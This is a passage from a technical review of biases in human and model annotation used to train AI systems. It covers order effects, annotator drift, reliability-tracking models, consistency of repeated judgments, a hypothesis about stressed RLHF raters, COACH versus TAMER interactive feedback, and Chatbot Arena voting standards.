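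Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the translations in a separate random order. Suppose a translation's score rises by 0.09 when it follows a good translation and falls by 0.09 when it follows a bad one. If 15 workers share an order, their average score for each translation is off by 0.09. With separate orders, some workers see the translation after a good one and others after a bad one, so the typical error in the average falls to 0.09/√15, or about 0.02.

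The effective number of votes is another measure of this loss. If the workers' other errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.7, the shared order gives their total errors a correlation of about 0.016. Fifteen workers then count as about 12 independent workers, and no number of workers can count as more than about 61. The loss is mild compared with that of the language-model judges, but hiring more people can't remove it.

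Showing all workers the items in the same order can also lead agreement-based methods such as Dawid–Skene to overestimate the workers' reliability. Giving each worker a separate order may reduce agreement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator rated the texts in a separate random order, and one reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. The paper suggests that differences in order may explain some of the disagreement between annotators. A fall in agreement after a switch to separate orders is therefore not proof that the labels have become worse.

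Each judgment is still biased by earlier ones even when each annotator sees the items in a different order. If a dataset has only one label per item, this bias can't be averaged out for that item. A reward model can still average over similar items if the order is unrelated to their content. But when a system learns during data collection, developers can't fully randomise the order, because the outputs for later comparisons don't exist yet.

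### Order effects in labelling hateful tweets

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) studies an item's position in a batch rather than the label before it. It uses 3,000 tweets, in batches of 50, that 908 people had labelled for hate speech and offensive language. About 15 people, split between five versions of the interface, labelled each tweet.

Annotators were less likely to label a tweet "hate speech" or "offensive" when it came later in a batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to get the "hate speech" label and 4.5 points less likely to get the "offensive" label. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as possible causes. They could not test for contrast or anchoring because everyone who labelled a batch saw the tweets in the same order.

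The shared order also weakens the main finding. The analysis treats 44,550 labels as independent, but all the labels for a tweet come from the same position. If a few clearly offensive tweets landed early by chance, every annotator's labels for them would make the decline look steeper. With a correlation of 0.3 between labels for the same tweet, 15 labels would carry about as much information as three independent ones, and the standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in "offensive" labels would still be significant at the 5% level, but the decline in hate-speech labels would not.

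Stronger evidence comes from experiments that control what people see first. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler asked people to score the sentiment of product reviews from 1 to 5. Starting with very positive reviews lowered the scores overall, and starting with very negative ones raised them. Toker and colleagues call this anchoring, but the scores moved away from the starting reviews, as in a contrast effect.

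They then added three warm-up reviews and discarded the scores for them. When they chose these reviews using rules learned from earlier data, the average error on the next 15 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.47, compared with 0.54 for three random reviews. The rules were to start with a review that wasn't extreme, put a very negative one second and a middling one third, and prefer reviews that people agreed on for the second and third positions. The rules also worked for hotel reviews, where the error fell from 0.21 to 0.16. Unlike giving each annotator a separate random order, warm-up items improve each annotator's own scores, but here they meant scoring a fifth more reviews.

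Another option is to let annotators revise earlier answers. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a method for rating translations, combines this with shuffling the documents. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, warn that revising takes more effort and lets a judge who favours one competitor lower the others' scores.

One proposed method corrects the scores afterwards. It models each score as depending on the item's position and its rank among the items so far. Suppose an evaluator with no prior knowledge tries to guess each item's percentile. The first item gets 50 whatever its quality. If the second is worse, it gets 33, and if the third falls between them, it gets 50. The first and third items have the same raw score, but the ranks implied by the scores and positions show that the first is better. In simulations and on crowdsourced data, the method's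 algorithm often recovered the true ranking better than the raw scores did. It can help when items are rated in only one order, as in a competition, and scores can't be averaged across different orders.

### Putting the previous label in the confusion matrix

If developers have recorded the order of the labels, they can also use the previous label when inferring the true ones. *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) does this for text tagging, in which annotators mark stretches of text such as names. Each word is labeled B if it begins a stretch, I if it continues one, and O if it is outside any stretch.

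Simpson and Gurevych's sequential confusion matrix depends not only on the true label k but also on r′, the label that the same annotator gave the previous word:

A_m(r | k, r′) = P(annotator m answers r, given true label k and previous answer r′).

For example, if an annotator tends to mark stretches that are too long, A_m(I | O, I) is greater than A_m(O | O, I). After labelling one word I, they are more likely to label the next word I than O, even though it is outside the stretch. The model also gives a probability close to zero to impossible sequences, such as an I straight after an O.

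A word's true label also depends on the labels of neighbouring words, since many names have more than one word. The model represents this dependence with a separate table of transition probabilities, which helps distinguish patterns in the text from annotators' habits.

The researchers tested the model on names in news articles, descriptions of participants in medical trials, and arguments for or against a topic. Between 47 and 312 crowd workers labelled each dataset, about five or six per document. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of marked stretches of text that are correct with the share of true stretches that the method finds.

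| Method | Names | Trial participants | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.4 | 64.3 | 34.8 |
| Dawid–Skene | 74.4 | 68.7 | 47.4 |
| Full model, ordinary confusion matrix | 75.8 | 68.2 | 56.8 |
| Full model, sequential confusion matrix | 77.4 | 72.8 | 60.1 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the confusion matrix includes the previous label. Including it added 1.6, 4.6 and 3.3 points. The rest of the improvement over Dawid–Skene came from other parts of the model, such as the transition table.

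The extra detail makes the model harder to fit. The names task has nine labels (B and I for each of four kinds of name, plus O), so an ordinary confusion matrix has 72 free entries and a sequential one has 648, before ruling out impossible sequences. Without the transition table, the sequential version fell to 52.5 on names, well below majority vote, while the ordinary version scored 76.3. Simpson and Gurevych also used documents with known answers to choose some settings, so the results depend partly on those answers.

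In *Modeling sequential annotations for sequence labeling with crowds*, Lu and Chow (2022) extend the idea to repeated words. When a word has appeared earlier in the text, their model uses the label the annotator gave it then, instead of the label of the preceding word. Trained on crowd labels for news articles, the model reached an F1 score of 64.1, compared with 62.5 for the best alternative they tested. They did not compare it with Simpson and Gurevych's model.

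These gains may not carry over to ratings. In text tagging, the previous label matters partly because there are rules about which labels can follow which. For yes-or-no judgments, the sequential model would give each annotator two confusion matrices, one for judgments after a "yes" and one for judgments after a "no". Suppose an annotator is 80% accurate after a "no", and a previous "yes" lowers the log-odds of another "yes" by 0.567, as in the event-order data. A "yes" after a "no" then favours a true yes by 4 to 1. A "yes" after another "yes" favours it by 5.6 to 1, because the annotator gave it despite leaning the other way. A "no" after a "yes" favours a true no by only 2.9 to 1.

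Simpson and Gurevych's model could also correct for errors that annotators share because they saw the items in the same order. It assumes that annotators err independently given the true labels and their own previous labels. If ten workers have all just said "yes", the model assigns each a higher probability of wrongly saying "no" next, so it gives less weight to their agreement on "no". This works if the bias comes from the previous answer. If it comes from the previous item's content, the model would also need to include that item's quality.

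### Preference comparisons

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether one human preference comparison affects the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit but doesn't carry it out, and notes that records of what annotators saw earlier are usually unavailable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people judged 20 pairs each, but the experiment tested whether they noticed when the researchers swapped their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues cite older research on order effects, but they measure inconsistency across similar prompts, not the influence of the previous item.

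Comparisons may be less vulnerable to contrast than ratings, because if an excellent answer raises the annotator's standard, it does so for both options in the next pair. But an annotator who has chosen the left-hand answer several times may feel that the right-hand one is due. Suppose β = 1, the better answer is on the left, and its reward is 1 higher. If a previous left-hand choice lowers the log-odds of choosing left again by 0.567, the annotator picks the better answer 61% of the time instead of 73%. Randomising which answer appears on the left would stop this effect from favouring one kind of answer, but the added noise would make the annotator look less reliable.

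Researchers could test whether the side an annotator chose in one comparison affects their next choice by adding that side as a predictor in a Bradley–Terry model. That requires knowing who made each comparison, in what order, and which answer was on the left.

The evidence from language-model judges is more direct. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts. The earlier verdicts shifted the models' answers by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50. The direction of the shift is unclear, because the paper describes it as towards the earlier verdicts, but its scores, as defined, indicate a shift away from them. Either way, a developer can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each item, which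 isn't possible with people.

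## Annotators whose reliability changes as they work

Practice, boredom and fatigue can change an annotator's accuracy over hundreds of judgments. Researchers call this change drift, and it is much slower than an annotator's reaction to the previous item. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) adds other causes, such as knowledge that goes out of date and changes in the kind of item that customers want labelled.

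Most of the estimators described so far give each annotator a single score for all of their work. If an annotator's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% halfway through, that score ends up at 75%. On a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the odds that a label is correct are 9 to 1 for the early labels and 1.5 to 1 for the late ones, but the estimator uses 3 to 1 for all of them.

### Months of steady work

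The best evidence that one score is enough comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, in which Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed millions of image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some workers described parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about it, and others checked those questions and answers. Collecting the descriptions took nine months, and the other tasks took three. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, each involving several annotations.

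| Task | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Here, work counts as accurate if a majority of other workers approved it, and a checker's vote counts as accurate if it matched the majority. This measure could miss a change that all the workers shared. But when new workers voted on 15,000 of the descriptions and answers six months later, they reached the same verdict 99.3% of the time.

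Workers' accuracy on their first few tasks was a good guide to their later accuracy. Among people who wrote questions for at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to perform at the overall average. With practice, checkers became about 25% faster but hardly more accurate. About 7% of the workers writing descriptions relied on generic phrases that would fit almost any image, a shortcut that accuracy scores don't measure.

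Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,134 workers, rejecting a worker's submissions if their accuracy on recent test items fell below a threshold, set at either 70% or 96%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every condition, so workers with the easier threshold did not slack off. But of the 267 workers who faced the higher threshold and could see their own score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

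### Larger swings and sudden lapses

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, concluded that workers' abilities change over time. Their dataset, NetEaseCrowd, contains six million labels that 2,413 workers gave over about six months. The questions had three possible answers, such as which of three gestures differs most from the others, and came in sets that could be completed in a short time, such as a day. On some sets, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall average by more than 50 percentage points. For two workers with over 50,000 labels each, the correlation between accuracy on one set and accuracy on sets soon afterwards was above 0.3.

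If annotators' accuracy changes between sets, estimating it separately for each set should produce better labels. It did for nine of the ten methods that Wang and colleagues compared with majority voting. Label accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.2% with Dawid–Skene, and from 95.3% to 96.7% with the most accurate method.

These results do not separate drift from other causes of changing accuracy. Each set contains one type of question, so a worker who is good at gesture questions and poor at face questions would show large swings even if their reliability never changed. Runs of similar sets would also make a worker's accuracy similar from one set to the next. Seven of the ten methods did better with a score for each set than with a score for each question type, so question type probably doesn't explain all the variation, but sets of the same type can still differ in difficulty. Chance may explain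 some of the largest swings, because the analysis counts every set a worker took part in, even if they answered only a few questions.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined how workers' accuracy changed within single sessions, using CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories such as "cat" or "truck". Between the first 100 images and the last 100, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then got sharply worse. Another worker's accuracy dropped to about 15% for some 20 images, then recovered. Difficulty does not explain these falls, because other workers stayed accurate on the same images.

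Those 18 people are only 0.7% of the workers. If everyone had a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the dataset's average, about one worker's accuracy would fall this much by chance. The accuracy of weaker workers varies more by chance, and some of the 18 seem to have clicked at random for most of the session, but a few people clearly got worse.

### Selection and time scale

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a few people can change much more than the average of three points. CIFAR-10H suggests that such people are rare.

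The long-term workers on Mechanical Turk were also a selected group. They needed an approval rating of 95% to take the job, and the main analysis excluded anyone who did fewer than 100 tasks. People who got tired or bored could leave. In CIFAR-10H, each worker had a fixed quota of 200 images, so someone who lost interest partway through may have labeled the rest carelessly.

Averages over long periods can hide short lapses, too. The median long-term checker cast about 9,000 votes. If their accuracy dropped from 88% to 15% for 20 votes in a row, their average accuracy over the tenth of their votes containing that lapse, about 900 votes, would fall by only 1.6 percentage points.

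One score per annotator therefore seems adequate for simple, uniform tasks that people can leave when they tire. It is riskier for mixed tasks and fixed shifts. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

### A fixed curve for attention

One way to model drift is to assume it has a particular shape. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) does this with a model called A3C, in which attention rises as an annotator settles in and falls as they tire.

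The hidden state is annotator w's attention after i items, which follows the curve of a Poisson distribution:

t_w(i) = e^(−m) mⁱ / i!, where m = N_w / λ_w.

N_w is the number of items given to the annotator, and the model estimates λ_w from the data. The transition from one item to the next involves no chance, since λ_w fixes the whole curve. Attention peaks at about item m. (The paper describes λ_w itself as the number of items after which attention falls, which does not match the formula.)

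Attention affects the quality of a label, q, through the rule p(q | t) ∝ t, which Tu and colleagues intend to mean that a more attentive annotator is more likely to be right. The probability of the observed label a, given the true label y, is then

P(a | y, q) = q if a = y, and 1 − q otherwise.

A3C also uses the content of the items, assuming that similar images or documents usually have the same true label. It fits the whole model with a version of EM. This method approximates the distribution of the hidden scores behind the true labels, then searches numerically for attention curves and label qualities that make the observed answers more probable.

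To test the attention curve, Tu and colleagues simulated new answers for four datasets, with label quality following either a Poisson curve or a bell curve. Modelling attention raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points over the same model without it. On bird images, accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.6%. These gains are close to a best case because the simulated annotators behaved as the model assumes. On the original human answers, the researchers tested only the version without attention.

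The Poisson curve is also an implausible description of how people's attention changes. Its width depends on where it peaks, so an annotator whose attention peaks at item 20 would have 9% of that attention left at item 30 and almost none at item 40.

### Updating the estimate after each item

A curve with a single peak cannot represent a lapse followed by a recovery. Other models let the annotator's hidden state change between items and re-estimate it after each item.

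Suppose an annotator, like those in the first section, is 90% accurate when fresh and 60% accurate when tired. Before each item, they have a 5% chance of becoming tired if fresh and a 20% chance of recovering if tired. In the long run they are fresh 80% of the time and 84% accurate, so the odds that one of their labels on a yes-or-no question is correct are 5.25 to 1.

Now the developer slips in two gold items, and the annotator gets both wrong. After the first error, the probability that they were fresh falls from 80% to

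0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%.

The annotator may change state before the next item, so the probability that they are in the more accurate state becomes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 57.5%. The second error lowers this probability to 25%, and allowing for another change of state raises it to 39%. The expected accuracy of the next label is therefore 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.6, or about 72%, so the odds that it is correct are 2.5 to 1.

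If a colleague with a steady accuracy of 75% disagrees with that label, the colleague is now more likely to be right, by 1.2 to 1. A single score based on 100 earlier items, 84 of them correct, would fall only to 82% after the two errors. Using that score, we would still judge the first annotator more likely to be right, by 1.6 to 1.

Because the hidden-state model reacts quickly, it will sometimes lower its estimate of an annotator's reliability when that reliability hasn't changed. An annotator with a constant accuracy of 84% will get two items in a row wrong 2.6% of the time by chance, and the model will lower its estimate when that happens.

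Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, track annotators' changing accuracy without gold items. Their method keeps a set of weighted guesses about each annotator's current accuracy, updates the weights over time, and uses the results to decide whom to ask. It produced significantly better labels than asking everyone and taking a majority vote. *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) also treats accuracy as a hidden state, estimating each item's label and then updating the annotators' accuracy. Simpson, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers*, used a dynamic model to study how volunteers' performance changed in a citizen-science project on supernovae. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015),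 in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, use response times as further evidence, to infer whether each judgment was a genuine attempt.

Without gold items, a model has to score annotators against labels inferred from their own answers. If two annotators in the example tire together, their agreement on yes-or-no questions falls from 82% to 52%. A batch of harder items could cause the same fall.

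Mou and colleagues tested how much it helps to know whether an annotator's recent answers were right. Their system uses this information, among other things, to decide whether to classify an image itself or pass it to a person. They simulated the people from the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H workers. With the worker whose accuracy fell after about 120 images, the system was 93.7% accurate, compared with 90.4% for one that ignored time. But it was still 93.3% accurate without feedback on the person's answers. Most of the gain came from learning when in the session this worker's accuracy falls, which helps only if the fall happens at the same point again. Recent results were more useful when the simulated person departed from the learned pattern, adding 0.58 points in one test.

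### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions can reveal changes in people's preferences without an answer key.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details, participants compared answers to queries from their own chat histories. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

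If both judgments were independent attempts to report a settled preference, 68% agreement would imply 80% accuracy per judgment under the formula for two annotators. The real accuracy may be higher, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points even if all of them are independent, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be chance.

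Repeating an item once cannot distinguish drift from noise. An annotator who has a stable preference but reports it noisily, and doesn't remember their first answer, will contradict themselves as often after ten minutes as after three days. If an annotator drifts, agreement between their answers should fall as the gap grows, so testing for drift requires repeats at several intervals.

Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme case in the PRISM dataset, where one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In another dataset, PluriHarms, they found that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority harm verdicts. They counted an inconsistency when one person's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering pushed the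 verdicts towards "harmful".

The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they have read the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They also doubt that carelessness is the main cause of inconsistency, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently. Ambiguity is a better explanation when an item can reasonably be judged in more than one way. One person rated the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Annotators may also have no preference to report about some items, such as a routine greeting.

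The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to problems such as misreading, and one to a real but unsettled view. This is weak evidence about what the annotators were thinking, because the researchers relied partly on the content of the exchange, so someone who rated greetings carelessly would look the same as someone who had no preference about them.

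Annotators with settled preferences can also label inconsistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people reverse themselves most often when two options have similar rewards, which fits the lower agreement on "slightly better" pairs. Giving all of an annotator's labels less weight makes sense if the annotator is careless, but if the inconsistency comes from close or meaningless comparisons, it would also discount their clear judgments on other pairs.

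### Stress that affects many annotators

Random inconsistency tends to average out over many judgments, but the drift described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* would not. The paper proposes that annotators under prolonged psychological strain, for example from reading about violence and abuse, come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. This hypothesis is untested. The paper has no preference data showing such a shift, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation.

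Let p₀ be the probability that annotators prefer the more validating of two answers under normal conditions, δ the change in that probability under strain, and f the share of judgments that people make under strain. The average preference is then

p̄ = p₀ + fδ.

If p₀ is 50%, strain adds 15 points and a fifth of judgments are affected, the average is 53%. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions does not remove the extra three points. Correlation between annotators does not change the size of the shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

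A reward model that fits the 53% exactly gives the validating answer an extra reward of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or δ.

The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their cumulative exposure to the material, which only someone with a company's internal annotation records could test. The other four concern the trained models:

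- Unconditional validation should be strongest in replies about trauma or loneliness and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of annotators, under different working conditions, should differ most on prompts about trauma.
- When a user is distressed, affected models should offer more validation relative to redirection.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models should lean towards supportive engagement over formulaic refusals.

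Confirming these four predictions would be only weak evidence that annotators were stressed, since a company may have chosen to make its chatbot warm, and later training or hidden instructions can also change its tone. Even the first prediction could be misleading if the annotators with the most exposure also judged different items. A better test would give annotators the same comparisons at randomly chosen points in their work. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for topic, model version and instructions.

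## COACH and feedback that depends on the learner's past behaviour

In interactive training, a person watches an agent act and praises or corrects it as it goes. If the person praises the agent less and less over a session, they may be getting tired, or the agent may have improved and they now take its good behaviour for granted. These two causes are easy to confuse. RLHF-Blender lists the agent's progress as an influence on feedback quality, but progress can also change what a piece of feedback means.

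### Fixed and relative judgments

TAMER ("training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement"), an early method by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the feedback a person will give to each action in each situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that this method assumes feedback depends on the quality of the action and not on how the agent currently behaves.

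MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that people judge an action relative to the agent's current policy, meaning its usual way of choosing actions. Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), interprets feedback as the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected total reward if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is to take a first than to follow the policy throughout.

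Suppose an agent chooses between a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. If it picks the good action 20% of the time, its usual value is 0.2, so the good action gets feedback of 0.8. Once it picks the good action 90% of the time, its usual value is 0.9 and the same action gets only 0.1. Feedback can also change sign, as when a new action worth 0.6 would get 0.4 at first and −0.3 later.

A model that gives each score a fixed meaning treats the scores of 0.8 and 0.1 as noise around an average of 0.45, which makes the trainer look unreliable. The problem is worse if the model records only praise and criticism. A trainer who always praises the 0.6 action in the first half of a session and always criticises it in the second half appears to answer at random. But the trainer is consistent, because adding the agent's usual value to the score for the good action gives 1 both times (0.8 + 0.2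 and 0.1 + 0.9).

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that relative feedback is also a good way to teach. It tapers off as the learner forms a habit, so the trainer has less to do. The trainer can also reward a partly right action when it improves on the learner's current behaviour, then discourage it later.

### The virtual dog study

To test whether people give feedback this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

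The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. It made three trips, and on the third it always took a safe but roundabout path. On the first two it walked through the green squares, took the same roundabout path, or took the best path, depending on the condition. The researchers also told participants at the start that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good". The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third trip.

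| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to criticise it otherwise. The "bad" condition differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01). Fatigue can't explain the difference, because people in all three conditions had already watched two trips.

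The results don't match the advantage exactly. A dog that keeps to its usual path has an advantage of about zero, and if it gets worse, its advantage is negative, so the "good" condition should have drawn the harshest feedback. The "alright" condition drew the harshest feedback instead, although the difference between the two was not significant. Participants may have lost patience with a dog that had ignored their corrections twice.

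The study also can't distinguish whether people were judging this dog's progress or showing an ordinary contrast effect, which could arise even if another dog had taken the earlier steps. Showing people a different dog's bad behaviour first would help separate the two. The paper doesn't report the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise the averages are.

### How COACH learns

COACH puts the feedback f directly into the agent's update:

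Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

θ stands for the numbers that control the agent's behaviour, π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the agent tries some actions less often than others.

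The average update doesn't depend on the trainer's baseline. If a trainer adds the same amount to the feedback for every action in a situation, the additions cancel out on average because the probabilities of the actions must still add up to 1. In the example, feedback falls from 0.8 to 0.1 for the good action and from −0.2 to −0.9 for the bad one, but the average update stays the same because it depends only on the difference between them, which is still 1. A trainer who misjudges how well the agent usually does can therefore make learning noisier without changing its average direction, as long as the error is the same for every action.

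TAMER has no such protection. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a robot to stay still near a ball, with many rapid rewards, and then to move forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. When they rewarded it once more for staying, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than the feedback TAMER had learned to predict, so the prediction for staying fell below the prediction for moving.

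Delay is another difficulty. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, and the robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so 6 to 24 decisions could pass before the feedback arrived. TAMER spreads the feedback over recent actions according to an assumed distribution of delays. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reports that Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, learned Atari Bowling well with one distribution and badly with another.

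COACH instead assumes a fixed delay of d decisions and keeps a fading record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇π(s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}) / π(s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}), then θ ← θ + α f e.

The number λ controls how quickly the record fades. For ordinary feedback on the robot, λ was 0.95, which halves an action's weight in just under half a second. A special reward of +4 used λ = 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still kept 70% of its weight. The trainer could use this reward to reinforce a whole sequence of behaviour.

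The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, such as following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. The comparison is weak evidence because the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately gave the kind of tapering feedback that COACH is designed for.

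A simulation on a small grid gave more balanced results. When feedback equalled the advantage, COACH learned best, and 29% of TAMER's runs never improved. When every correct action earned the same praise throughout, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. According to Poole and Lee, COACH's neural-network version later beat Deep TAMER on tasks in the video game Minecraft and needed much less feedback.

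### What the convergence proofs cover

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines three kinds of feedback. Reward feedback scores only the immediate result of an action. Policy feedback is 1 if the trainer would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise. COACH assumes the third kind, advantage feedback.

They proved that a modified algorithm, E-COACH, converges under all three. It multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent may still not learn the best behaviour, because it may settle at a local optimum, where no small change helps, or at a saddle point, where some small changes would.

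The original COACH ignores discounting, and Shah and colleagues conclude that it can settle on poor behaviour under reward or policy feedback. In their example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10 a step later. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH always goes left because it behaves as if γ were 1. For advantage feedback, they accept the original argument that COACH converges.

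Each proof assumes that the trainer gives only one kind of feedback and applies it perfectly. The proof for policy feedback also assumes that the agent can earn points forever. In a task that ends at a goal, an agent one step away earns 1 for finishing. If it keeps stepping away and back instead, it earns 0 for each step away and 1 for each step back, for a discounted total of 4.7 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. MacGlashan and colleagues saw this kind of stalling in simulation when they gave Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fixed praise for correct actions.

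### A changed standard or a less reliable trainer

The research that Zhang and colleagues review found that some trainers mainly reward, some mainly punish and some hardly respond, and that instructions can change what a trainer's silence means. COACH can handle some of this variation, because praising good actions and ignoring bad ones creates the same difference in feedback as ignoring good actions and criticising bad ones.

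Mixing standards within one situation is more harmful. Suppose a trainer judges familiar actions by how much they improve on the agent's usual behaviour, but judges new actions by their absolute worth. If the usual behaviour is worth 0.9, a familiar action worth 1 gets feedback of 0.1, while a new action worth 0.6 gets feedback of 0.6. COACH would then push the agent towards the worse action.

Fatigue and a higher standard can both reduce a trainer's praise for a good action from 0.8 to 0.1, so researchers who record only praise can't tell them apart. They can if they also record criticism of the bad action, which shrinks from −0.2 to −0.025 when a tired trainer responds at one-eighth strength but grows to −0.9 when the trainer's standard rises. If the trainer has stopped paying attention and responds at random, good and bad actions get about the same feedback on average.

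Researchers therefore need feedback on good and bad actions from the same stage of training. A skilled agent makes few mistakes, so researchers may have to insert some. They could also bring back an earlier version of the agent without telling the trainer. If the trainer's standard depends on the agent's behaviour, the trainer should start giving more praise again after noticing the change, but a tired trainer should still give little feedback. Asking trainers to predict the agent's next action would show whether they misjudge its current policy.

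These tests require a record of which version of the agent the trainer was judging and when the trainer gave no feedback. Time on task and breaks matter too, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that RLHF datasets usually don't record either.

### Rising standards for chatbots

The closest recent evidence on language models comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose one, call a tie or say both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

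In their model, a voter picks the better of two answers, or rejects both if the better one falls below a threshold. If the answers have qualities of 0.6 and 0.4, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the vote from the first answer to "both are bad", even though the first answer is still better.

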